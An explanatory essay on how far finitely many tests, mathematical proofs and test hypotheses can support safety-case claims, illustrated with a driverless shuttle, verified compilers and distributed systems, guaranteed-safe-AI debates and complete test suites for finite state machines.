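# Can a finite set of tests justify a safety claim? Testing, proof and the argument in safety cases

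## What does a safety case claim, and what part do tests play in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft, and more recently for automated vehicles and AI models. The developer usually prepares the case, a reviewer examines it, and a regulator, a board or a responsible official decides whether the system may go into service. Much of the evidence comes from tests, which cover only a tiny part of what the system can meet in use. For more than fifty years, engineers and computer scientists have disagreed about when such a sample can justify the safety claim without proof about the untested situations.

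The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move away from prescriptive rules. Instead, the regulator sets a safety goal, and the developer chooses how to meet it and has to show that the system does. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The paper also reports criticisms of the approach. There is little robust evidence that it works, and without the right attitude a safety case can turn into paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan showed.

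On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that these rules too are built around a safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group on automated driving, had told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Under such rules a passed test is one piece of evidence among others, and someone has to argue what can be concluded from it.

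### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), asks its contractors for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for its application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It divides a safety case into objectives (the claim), arguments, evidence and scope (the context in which the case holds). It requires the claim to be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the best methods available" describes a process, and it could be true of an unsafe system. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

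Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle that, on each trip, turns out of a side road onto a road where other traffic has right of way. The claim is that the shuttle merges without an unacceptable risk of collision. The context limits this claim to one version of the software and to junctions of this layout with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight without snow or fog. The argument might run as follows.

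1. The shuttle needs at most six seconds to pull out and reach the speed of the traffic. (Evidence: timed runs on a test track, fully loaded, on a wet surface.)
2. The shuttle detects every approaching vehicle at a distance of 150 metres or more. In six seconds a car at 70 km/h, which is faster than almost anyone drives on this road, covers about 117 metres. (Evidence: sensor trials and traffic counts.)
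3. The shuttle pulls out only when every detected vehicle is more than six seconds away. (Evidence: several thousand merges in a simulator, a few hundred at a real junction, and a review of the control software.)

If all three steps hold, no car travelling at 70 km/h or less reaches the junction before the shuttle is up to speed. The word "every" is open to doubt because the trials covered only some vehicles, kinds of light and distances. A parked lorry that hides an approaching car would make the second step false, however many trials had gone well. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater.

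Tests are only one source of evidence in a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's online guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information. The Ministry ordinarily prefers tests to show that a system meets a requirement, but accepts analysis where tests cannot show this, for instance when engineers calculate the rate of a rare failure from the known failure rates of the parts. It wants diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. It also requires methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. Tests are good at finding such evidence. A thousand clean merges in the simulator only support the third step, but one premature pull-out refutes it, unless the simulator is at fault.

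Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn against relying too heavily on tests. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not because it didn't crash when they tested it. They seem right about where safety comes from, but a reviewer still has to find out whether those decisions worked, and tests matter a good deal for that.

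### Why nobody tests everything

A *test configuration* is one situation in which testers run the system and judge it, with a value specified for every parameter. One configuration might have a car 90 metres away at 55 km/h, a wet road, eight passengers on board and low sun from the left. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer designed an automated system. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The ODD defines which situations can arise, and the *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the situations that the system will meet in use. On the shuttle's route, most merges might involve two or three cars at ordinary speeds, and one in many thousands might involve a speeding motorcycle.

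A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the system passed a test. It can be a program, a measurement or a person watching. If the shuttle's oracle registers only physical contact, a merge that forces another driver to brake hard counts as a pass. *Coverage* is the share of some list of things (code branches, parameter combinations, scenario types) that the tests have exercised, and it is only as informative as the list. Testers who have run each of forty scenario types once have covered all the scenario types but almost none of the configurations.

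Most systems have too many possible configurations to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Physical systems have the same problem. If the merge is described by ten parameters with only ten values each, there are 10¹⁰ configurations. Testing them on a track, at five minutes each, would take about 95,000 years. A simulator that runs a thousand merges a second would need about 116 days, which a well-funded developer might accept for a single version of the software. With five more parameters, it would need about 32,000 years. The grid also leaves out every value between its points, so tests at 50 and 60 km/h could miss a failure at 57.

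In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication of two 27-bit integers on a circuit in his university's machine. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each they would have taken more than 10,000 years. This led to his often-quoted remark that a programmer can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

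Dijkstra's remark concerns testing a mechanism as a black box, though people often take it as a verdict on all testing. A tester who knows only the inputs and outputs can only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure, and he went on to ask how programmers should structure programs so that people can reason about them. The remark therefore does not rule out using knowledge of the structure to let one test stand for many, or testing every input when the set is small. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, gives the second exception and adds that a test can establish the absence of bugs for the very input tested. That holds only if the program behaves the same way each time. Dijkstra thought it hopeless to establish correctness "beyond even the mildest doubt", which is a different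 question from whether a sample can show that failures are rare.

Dijkstra wanted every multiplication to be right, even though the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will be given. Someone who knows something about the operational profile, meaning the demands the circuit is likely to face, may be able to rely on a weaker claim.

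### What "tested and found safe" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

A safety claim can mean that no case in the domain fails, for example that no merge within the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) ends in a collision. Unless every case is tested, this claim needs either a proof, which covers all cases but only for a mathematical description of the system, or an assumption that extends the results of passed tests to untested cases. One might assume that a shuttle which merges safely in front of a car 90 metres away also does so when the same car, at the same speed, is farther away, say at 120 metres. One test then covers infinitely many configurations, provided the assumption is true. It could be false if the sensors lose small vehicles at long range, in which case the test would show only that the shuttle merged safely in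 the configuration tested.

It can also mean that the probability of failure is below some bound, with a stated confidence, such as fewer than one collision in 100,000 merges at 95 per cent confidence. We can calculate statistically how low a bound a given number of clean tests supports. The claim can be true of a faulty system because, as Rushby (2017) stresses in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, a fault causes a failure only if the circumstances of use trigger it. Suppose the shuttle pulls out in front of motorcycles doing more than 80 km/h, always causing a collision, but otherwise never errs. The statistical claim holds on a road where the shuttle meets such a motorcycle at the wrong moment once in 200,000 merges, but fails on a road popular with motorcyclists, where this happens once in 2,000 merges. The claim that no case fails is false on both roads, because the software has the same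 fault.

A safety claim can also mean that the risk is low enough to accept for this deployment. The UK Ministry of Defence defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. A shuttle that merges 200 times a day merges 73,000 times a year. At exactly one collision per 100,000 merges, it would average 0.73 collisions a year, and a fleet of fifty would average about 36. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly people get hurt, what they would otherwise have travelled in, and what it would cost to do better, and more test merges can't settle it. Under British practice, risks should be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which involves weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The Ministry leaves that judgement to a named accountable person.

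Some fields state the threshold for acceptable risk as a number. Rushby cites American aviation guidance that sets about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and 10⁻⁷ for the next most severe. Buhl and colleagues offer, purely as an illustration for AI, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year on the probability of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. A threshold makes the judgement about acceptable risk explicit, but someone still has to choose the number, and that choice does not depend on death tolls alone. Rushby compares about 35,000 deaths a year on American roads with 3 to 70 from terrorism, and observes that dread plays a large part in what the public will tolerate.

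These claims are easy to confuse. If a developer runs ten thousand tests without a failure and announces that the vehicle is safe, the tests are, at best, evidence for a bound on the failure probability. The public may well take the announcement to mean that the vehicle never fails, while the regulator needs to know whether the risk is acceptable. Even a proof that no merge ends in a collision would not settle that question by itself, because a shuttle that never hits anything may still pull away so hard that standing passengers fall. Rushby therefore asks whether the requirements capture what people wanted and whether the assumptions describe the actual world, as well as whether the system satisfies its specification.

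Experts disagree about how much of a safety case tests can support. Some researchers think a finite set of tests can be enough, even for the claim that no case fails, if the developer states and can defend the assumptions that extend the results to untested cases. Others think only a proof can justify a critical claim, because a sample may always miss the class of inputs that matters. Many safety engineers think neither is enough alone, because a proof relies on assumptions about the physical system that somebody has to check by measurement, and passed tests support no claim beyond their own results without an argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's demand for diverse evidence fits that view.

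## What does a mathematical proof establish, and what does it leave to testing?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers first write a model of the system and its surroundings in a language exact enough to calculate with. They then state the property in the same language, for instance that a vehicle's distance from an obstacle is always greater than zero. Finally, they prove, usually with a program, that the property holds in every situation the model allows. They still have to check by measurement whether the real system behaves as the model does.

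### A proof that a shuttle stops in time

Suppose the town's driverless shuttle drives at no more than 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. It measures the distance to the obstacle ten times a second. If the reading is more than 27.3 metres, the shuttle carries on; otherwise it brakes fully until it stops. In the model, the first reading is above 27.3 metres, and the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 1 metre. The brakes start to act within 0.4 seconds, and then slow the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second every second. The property to prove is that the shuttle never reaches the obstacle.

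1. Consider the first reading of 27.3 metres or less. A tenth of a second earlier the reading was above 27.3 metres, so the true distance was above 26.3 metres.
2. In that tenth of a second the shuttle travelled at most 1.39 metres, which leaves more than 24.91.
3. Before the brakes act, it travels at most another 5.56 metres, which leaves more than 19.35.
4. A vehicle that brakes from speed *v* at a rate *b* stops within *v*²/2*b*. Here that is 13.89²/10, or 19.29 metres, so the shuttle stops about six centimetres short in the worst case.

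If no reading ever falls to 27.3 metres, the shuttle never comes close enough to hit anything. The proof holds for every speed up to 50 km/h and every starting distance that gives a first reading above 27.3 metres. For a model with finitely many states, engineers can instead use a model checker, a program that searches every state the model can reach and either finds no violation of the property or prints the steps that lead to one.

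The proof relies on several assumptions that only measurement can support:

- **Friction and brakes.** The shuttle slows by at least 5 metres per second every second on every surface, slope and load in its operational design domain, with worn tyres and hot brakes.
- **Sensor error.** The sensor never overstates the distance by more than a metre, and never overlooks the obstacle.
- **Reaction time.** Readings arrive every tenth of a second and the brakes act within 0.4 seconds, even when the computer is busy.
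- **Speed.** The shuttle is really doing 50 km/h or less when its speedometer shows that.
- **Surroundings.** The obstacle stands still, and comes into view while the reading is still above 27.3 metres.
- **Computer.** The processor carries out the program as its manual describes. (Whether the program follows the braking rule is a further question, which another proof can answer.)

On wet leaves the brakes might slow the shuttle by only 4 metres per second every second. In the worst case the shuttle would then hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h, even though every step of the proof would still be valid.

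Real projects depend just as heavily on such assumptions. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) examined the control software in a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner. They distilled 20 properties from 88 requirements, and 12 of the properties needed assumptions about the physics of the aircraft. One property was that the guidance system can climb at a defined rate. The team proved that the software sends a command to pitch the nose up if the aircraft is climbing too slowly. They assumed that the aircraft then climbs faster, which aerospace experts confirmed but nobody proved.

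The work took about three person-months. Running the proofs took the least time, about 0.2 person-months, and the team spent more than twice as long on the assumptions about the physics. Even failed proof attempts were useful, because they exposed gaps in the model. In the version the team received, for example, the pilot's manual commands did not override the autopilot on all three axes.

### Where verified software has failed

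The clearest way to find out what a proof adds is to try to break verified software and see where it fails. One program tested this way was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions, and a mistake in that translation can make a correct program do the wrong thing.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool the researchers built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct meaning, so a difference in output showed that at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which. The comparison served as the test oracle, so nobody had to work out the correct output beforehand. In three years they reported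 more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. It found no bugs in the middle part of the compiler, where other compilers had many. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), by early 2011 the version of CompCert then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

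The Csmith results are strong evidence for the proof, but they come from a sample of programs. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the six years of testing covered none of these. A later generator found simple arithmetic bugs in two mature compilers, using expressions that Csmith could not produce. Unlike the other compilers, CompCert has a proof for its verified part, which gives a reason to expect no errors there on programs outside the sample.

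*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several servers that have to agree on their data even when messages go missing or a server crashes. The protocols that achieve this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading the code, writing test cases and using a tool that duplicated, reordered or dropped network messages and simulated disk errors.

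| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk) | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network always delivers a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions the tools accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program was true whatever the program did |
| Protocols | 0 | |

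Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and a function from its verified code ran out of stack space and crashed when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The other specification bug shows that a proof can succeed without covering a property users expect. Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the protection against duplicates, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count this protection as part of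 the guarantee. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, anyone who relied on the proof for this protection would have been mistaken.

The researchers looked for protocol bugs and found none, whereas known bugs in mature unverified systems include many of that kind. This suggests that the proofs prevented such bugs, although the researchers studied only three prototypes and may have missed some. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post, objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. That is a fair objection to any claim that proof is the best use of a budget, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were, which is more useful to testers. The code between verified and unverified parts was only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed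 at the weak spots detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A proof inside a driving safety case

In a safety case, the assumptions of a proof can become requirements that somebody has to test. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how this might work for a car that must not hit pedestrians. The paper divides the car into parts for sensing, planning and acting. It assumes that a proof exists, rather than carrying one out, and shows where the proof would fit in the argument.

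The claim starts as a numerical limit. In their example, a car may collide with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h at most once in 100,000 hours of driving on average. They assume that on an urban road with traffic at 50 km/h the car meets a pedestrian in its path about once in 1,000 hours, so at most one such encounter in 100 may end in a low-speed collision.

The proof leaves this probability aside. It would show that no collision happens at all, provided that four assumptions hold:

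- The planner requests full braking whenever the situation is no longer safe.
- The sensor's error in a pedestrian's position stays within a set tolerance, and a pedestrian who is ahead of the car never appears to be behind it.
- The car's actual acceleration exceeds the requested acceleration by no more than a set tolerance.
- Pedestrians move no faster than a stated limit.

The developer can then limit the probability of a collision by limiting how often the assumptions fail. If the assumptions about the planner, the sensor and the brakes fail in at most 1 encounter in 100 altogether, collisions happen in at most 1 in 100. The developer might allow 0.6 per cent for the sensor, 0.3 for the brakes and 0.1 for the planner. These figures can be added whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one assumption fails is never greater than the sum of the separate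 chances.

With a proof, engineers can check the sensor largely on recorded data that remains useful when the planner changes, whereas without one the developer has to test the whole car again after a change to any part. The assumption about pedestrians' speed has no share of the budget and no evidence to support it. Krook and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to validate it for the roads in question.

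The limit on severe collisions is harder to meet. The example allows a collision at over 40 km/h only once in a billion hours, which on the same road means once in a million encounters. The proof puts no limit on the speed of impact once an assumption has failed. So the assumptions would have to hold in all but one encounter in a million, or the developer would need separate evidence that most violations end in mild collisions.

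### Neural networks and the cost of proof

The sensing part of such a car usually contains a neural network, which computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A common unit, the ReLU, passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A typical property to prove is robustness, which means that the network still recognises a pedestrian in a given image if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

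A network with two units shows how such a proof works and why it is hard for large networks. Its output is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1. Each unit gives at most 1, so a quick upper bound on the output is 2. The output never exceeds 1, because only one unit can be active at a time, and one can prove this by treating positive and negative values of *x* separately. If every unit in a network had to be split like this, 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools use quick bounds to rule out most cases, but the work can still grow steeply with the size of the network.

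A robustness proof covers only images close to the one it starts from. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out that developers use machine learning for perception because nobody has such a definition. They also judged that the verification tools of the time could not handle the scale of deep networks.

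They leave the network unproved and put a small verified monitor between it and the brakes. To drive on, the main system must send the monitor a certificate, a selection of laser scanner readings that are supposed to show a clear lane. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the lane and that the gaps between them are small. If so, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be closer than the stopping distance. The scanner signs its readings so that the main system cannot forge them.

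The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, so there was far less to verify. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic prover to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They also tested the design on a model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted a certificate that left out the snow and rejected one that left out the branches. But it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and a tall but very thin object could slip between the points. Engineers also still have to test the scanner and the brakes.

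Proofs of larger programs have taken a lot of work. According to Jackson and colleagues, seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, needed about 200,000 lines of proof, written by hand in 25 to 30 person-years. AI systems can now write such proofs, and a small, trusted program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. That could save most of the effort on a project like seL4. It would have saved much less on the NASA project, where automatic tools already did the proving and experts spent their time working out what to prove and what to assume about the aircraft.

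### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar approach for powerful AI systems in general. Developers would supply a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier would then show that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the proposal does not require a failure rate of zero.

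In an undated talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a suggestion by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that what they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools, though he gives no measurements. He wants formal verification to be one method among several.

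Other critics point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to look for bugs in its landing software, but the result could not rule out a short circuit or show that the landing would succeed. One analysis of Mars missions attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure to software and programming. The critics also doubt that anyone could build the models that the strongest claims need. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would have to check that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

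Defenders reply that the critics have chosen the wrong properties. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority, and proving that it does so requires no biology. That seems right, but the people who sign must then judge which sequences are harmful. Some defenders also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system can be proved safe. But the theorem guarantees a proof only of what follows from the axioms, and the dispute is about whether the axioms describe the actual machine.

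The best argument for proof is that it can cover inputs that an attacker might find and tests might miss. Tests that sample ordinary use can show that failures are rare in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an input that was not tested. A proof covers that input too, if it lies within the model. But an attacker can also step outside the model. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, whereas the usual model of a computer assumes that reading one cell cannot change another. A proof about the program would not have prevented this unless its model also included the electrical behaviour of the memory chips.

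In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that makes a physical machine do things. He argued that one can prove a theorem about an algorithm, but only experience can show what a machine will do. On this view, complete certainty about a running program is impossible even in principle.

Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it matters less for a safety case than it may seem, because a safety case claims acceptable risk, not certainty. It also matters more for some systems than for others. A model of a processor is easier to trust than an assumption about the minimum friction on wet leaves, because engineers design processors to behave like the model in the manual, and millions of identical chips provide evidence that they usually do.

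Some objections apply to every proof about a system, including one about pure software. The specification can omit something people wanted, the verification tool can be faulty, and the model can leave out a resource such as memory. Testers can look for these faults, and developers can reduce them by keeping the unverified parts small. Other objections arise only when the property concerns the physical world. Engineers cannot deduce how well brakes grip or how fast pedestrians move from logic alone, so they have to measure both on a sample of roads and pedestrians. The guaranteed-safe-AI proposal is most plausible for things people design to follow exact rules, such as signatures and access controls, and least plausible for the effect of a chatbot's answers on its readers, which nobody can model precisely enough to prove anything useful.

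## When do finitely many passed tests imply that every case is safe?

A few passed tests can prove that a system is correct in infinitely many cases if the tester already knows something about the system. An assumption that lets the tester infer from a passed test that untested cases are also correct is called a *test hypothesis*.

Suppose part of the shuttle's software computes the distance that the shuttle needs to stop. With the same brakes as before (a delay of 0.4 seconds, then 5 metres per second slower every second), the right answer at a speed of *v* metres per second is 0.4*v* + *v*²/10 metres. A tester runs the program at 0, 5 and 10 metres per second and gets the right answers: 0, 4.5 and 14 metres. Suppose the tester also knows that the program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, meaning an expression of the form *a* + *bv* + *cv*². Then the three tests prove that the program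 is right at every speed:

1. The difference between the program's answer and the right answer is itself a polynomial of degree at most 2.
2. This difference is zero at the three tested speeds.
3. A polynomial of degree at most 2 has at most two zeros, unless it is zero everywhere. So the difference is zero everywhere.

The same argument works for any degree. If both the program and the right answer are polynomials of degree at most *d*, then *d* + 1 tests at different points are enough.

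Suppose the program actually computes 0.4*v* + *v*²/10 − 0.01*v*(*v* − 5)(*v* − 10). The last term is zero at all three tested speeds, so the program passes. At 50 km/h its answer is 4.8 metres too short. This program would fail a fourth test at any new speed, but for any list of tested speeds there is a polynomial of higher degree that passes at all of them. Tests alone therefore can't establish the degree, and somebody has to read it from the code. The argument also needs exact answers. If each tested answer can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the answer at 50 km/h can be wrong by about half a metre, even when the degree really is 2.

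### When is a set of tests thorough?

In the 1970s computer scientists looked for a general version of this argument. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. They studied test criteria, which are rules about what a set of tests must include to count as thorough. "Run every statement of the program at least once" is a test criterion. Their theorem has two conditions, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarise in a survey of the field:

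- The criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that meet it give the same verdict. If the program passes one of them, it passes every other one too.
- The criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals an error.

If a program passes one test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion, it has no errors. Because the criterion is reliable, the program passes every test set that meets it, and because the criterion is valid, a program with an error would fail at least one of those sets.

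It is hard to know whether a criterion is both reliable and valid. For example, a program that should square a whole number but doubles it instead gives the right result only for 0 and 2. The criterion "test either 0 or 2" is reliable, since the program always passes, but it isn't valid. The criterion "test one number from 0 to 9" is valid but not reliable, because the verdict depends on the number chosen. "Test one number greater than 2" satisfies both conditions for this program, but a tester could only know that after finding the fault.

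According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion satisfies both conditions in general. Weyuker and Ostrand added in 1980 that every criterion satisfies at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error but passes every test set that meets the criterion, and these consistent results make the criterion reliable. A criterion that is reliable but not valid therefore provides no evidence that the program is correct. Researchers then largely gave up looking for ideal criteria and turned to practical approximations such as code coverage.

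Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example why exercising every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. The shuttle's six-second rule for pulling out is another example. Two tests, one with a car two seconds away and one with a car ten seconds away, exercise every statement and path. If a programmer typed 4 instead of 6, the program would pass both tests, but the shuttle would pull out in front of a car five seconds away.

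### Uniformity and regularity

The computer scientist Marie-Claude Gaudel and her colleagues started from the specification instead of the code. They defined an exhaustive test set, which contains every case the specification covers, and then asked what a tester must assume to replace it with a finite one. When the specification consists of equations, Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1992) obtain the exhaustive set by putting every combination of concrete values into every equation. Suppose the shuttle counts the tickets of the passengers who board, and the specification requires that the count after adding a ticket is the count before plus one. The exhaustive set then contains one test for every combination of a ticket number and a list of tickets already added, so it is infinite.

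Gaudel (1995), in *Testing can be formal, too*, shows that, under some minimal assumptions about the program, passing the exhaustive set is equivalent to satisfying the specification. A tester who runs only some of these tests is in effect making further assumptions. Two common ones are:

- *Uniformity.* If the program is right for one case in a certain class, it is right for every case in the class. With this assumption one ticket number can stand for all of them.
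- *Regularity.* If the program is right for all cases up to a certain size, it is right for cases of every size. With this assumption lists of up to three tickets can stand for lists of any length.

Together, the two assumptions reduce the infinite set to three tests, in which the tester adds a first, a second and a third ticket, but either assumption could be false. If the program stores the count in eight bits, the count drops from 255 to 0 when the next ticket arrives, and no list of three tickets reveals this. If the program can't read ticket numbers above 65,535, a test with ticket 12 won't reveal that. The mistyped threshold in the merging program also violates the uniformity assumption, because gaps of two and five seconds belong to the same class in the specification but not in the program.

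Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) describe a test plan as a combination of hypotheses, tests and an oracle. They call the plan practicable if the tests are finite in number, the oracle can judge each of them, no correct program fails and, if the hypotheses hold, every program that passes is correct. A tester who runs fewer tests therefore has to assume more. For example, one test is enough if the tester assumes uniformity over all possible inputs, meaning that a program that passes on one input would pass on all of them, but this assumes nearly everything the testing was meant to establish.

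### Complete test suites for finite state machines

Many controllers respond differently to an input depending on earlier inputs. The simplest model of such a system is a *finite state machine*. It is always in one of finitely many states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

One example is an interlock that stops the shuttle from driving off with its doors open. It receives a "door" signal whenever the doors open or close, and a "go" signal whenever the shuttle tries to pull away. It sends a response only to the "go" signal.

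| State | After "door" | After "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (at the start) | changes to Open | answers "permitted", stays Closed |
| Open | changes to Closed | answers "refused", stays Open |

A *complete test suite* is a finite set of tests that every correct system passes and every faulty system of a stated class fails. The class must be limited because no finite suite catches every faulty machine. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine can behave correctly for the first *N* inputs and go wrong afterwards (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). The traditional solution is to assume that the implementation has at most *m* states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) defines a suite as *m*-complete if every machine with at most *m* states that deviates from the specification does so on at least one of the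 tests.

Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to construct such suites in the 1970s, now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a compact description. Suppose that the specification has *n* states and the implementation at most *k* more, so that *m* = *n* + *k*. Each test joins three pieces:

1. a sequence from the *state cover*, a set of input sequences that reaches every state of the specification (for the interlock, no input at all, which leaves it in Closed, and "door", which leads to Open);
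2. any sequence of at most *k* + 1 inputs, including the empty one;
3. a sequence from the *characterisation set*, whose outputs distinguish any two states (for the interlock, "go" is enough, because the answer is "permitted" in one state and "refused" in the other).

If the interlock has no extra states, *k* is 0 and there are six combinations. One is a duplicate and two are the beginnings of longer tests, which leaves "go, go", "door, door, go" and "door, go, go". Passing these three tests proves that a two-state interlock answers every sequence of signals correctly, however long.

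In the general proof, the characterisation set shows that the state cover has led the implementation to at least *n* different states. There are at most *k* others, and *k* further inputs are enough to reach any of them, because until all are reached, some single input leads from a state already reached to a new one. One more input then tests every transition out of every state. If two of these input sequences brought the implementation to the same state but the specification to different ones, some sequence in the characterisation set would produce different answers from the specification but the same answers from the implementation, which would therefore fail a test. Each state of an implementation that passes therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the specification, and any longer sequence of inputs only repeats transitions that the tests have already checked.

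The proof also assumes that the implementation is deterministic and that the tester can reliably reset it before each test. An interlock that behaves differently when hot violates the first assumption unless temperature is one of its inputs.

### A hidden state that passes the suite

Suppose a programming error gives the interlock a third state, Stuck, which it enters the first time the doors open and then close. From then on it ignores the "door" signal and permits every request to pull away.

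| Test, after a reset | Correct answers to "go" | Answers of the faulty interlock |
|---|---|---|
| go, go | permitted, permitted | permitted, permitted |
| door, door, go | permitted | permitted |
| door, go, go | refused, refused | refused, refused |
| door, door, door, go | refused | permitted |

The faulty interlock passes all three tests in the suite and works at the first stop, but at the second stop the shuttle can drive off with its doors open. If the tester allows for one extra state, the W-method gives six tests, including the sequence in the last row.

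For this interlock, each extra state the tester allows for doubles the number of tests, because there are two possible inputs. Allowing for *k* extra states takes 3 × 2^*k* tests, so ten take 3,072. In general, the W-method needs at most *n*² × *p*^(*m* − *n* + 1) tests for a machine with *p* possible inputs (Huang and Peleska, 2021, *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*). This bound grows with the square of *n* but exponentially with the number of extra states, *m* − *n*.

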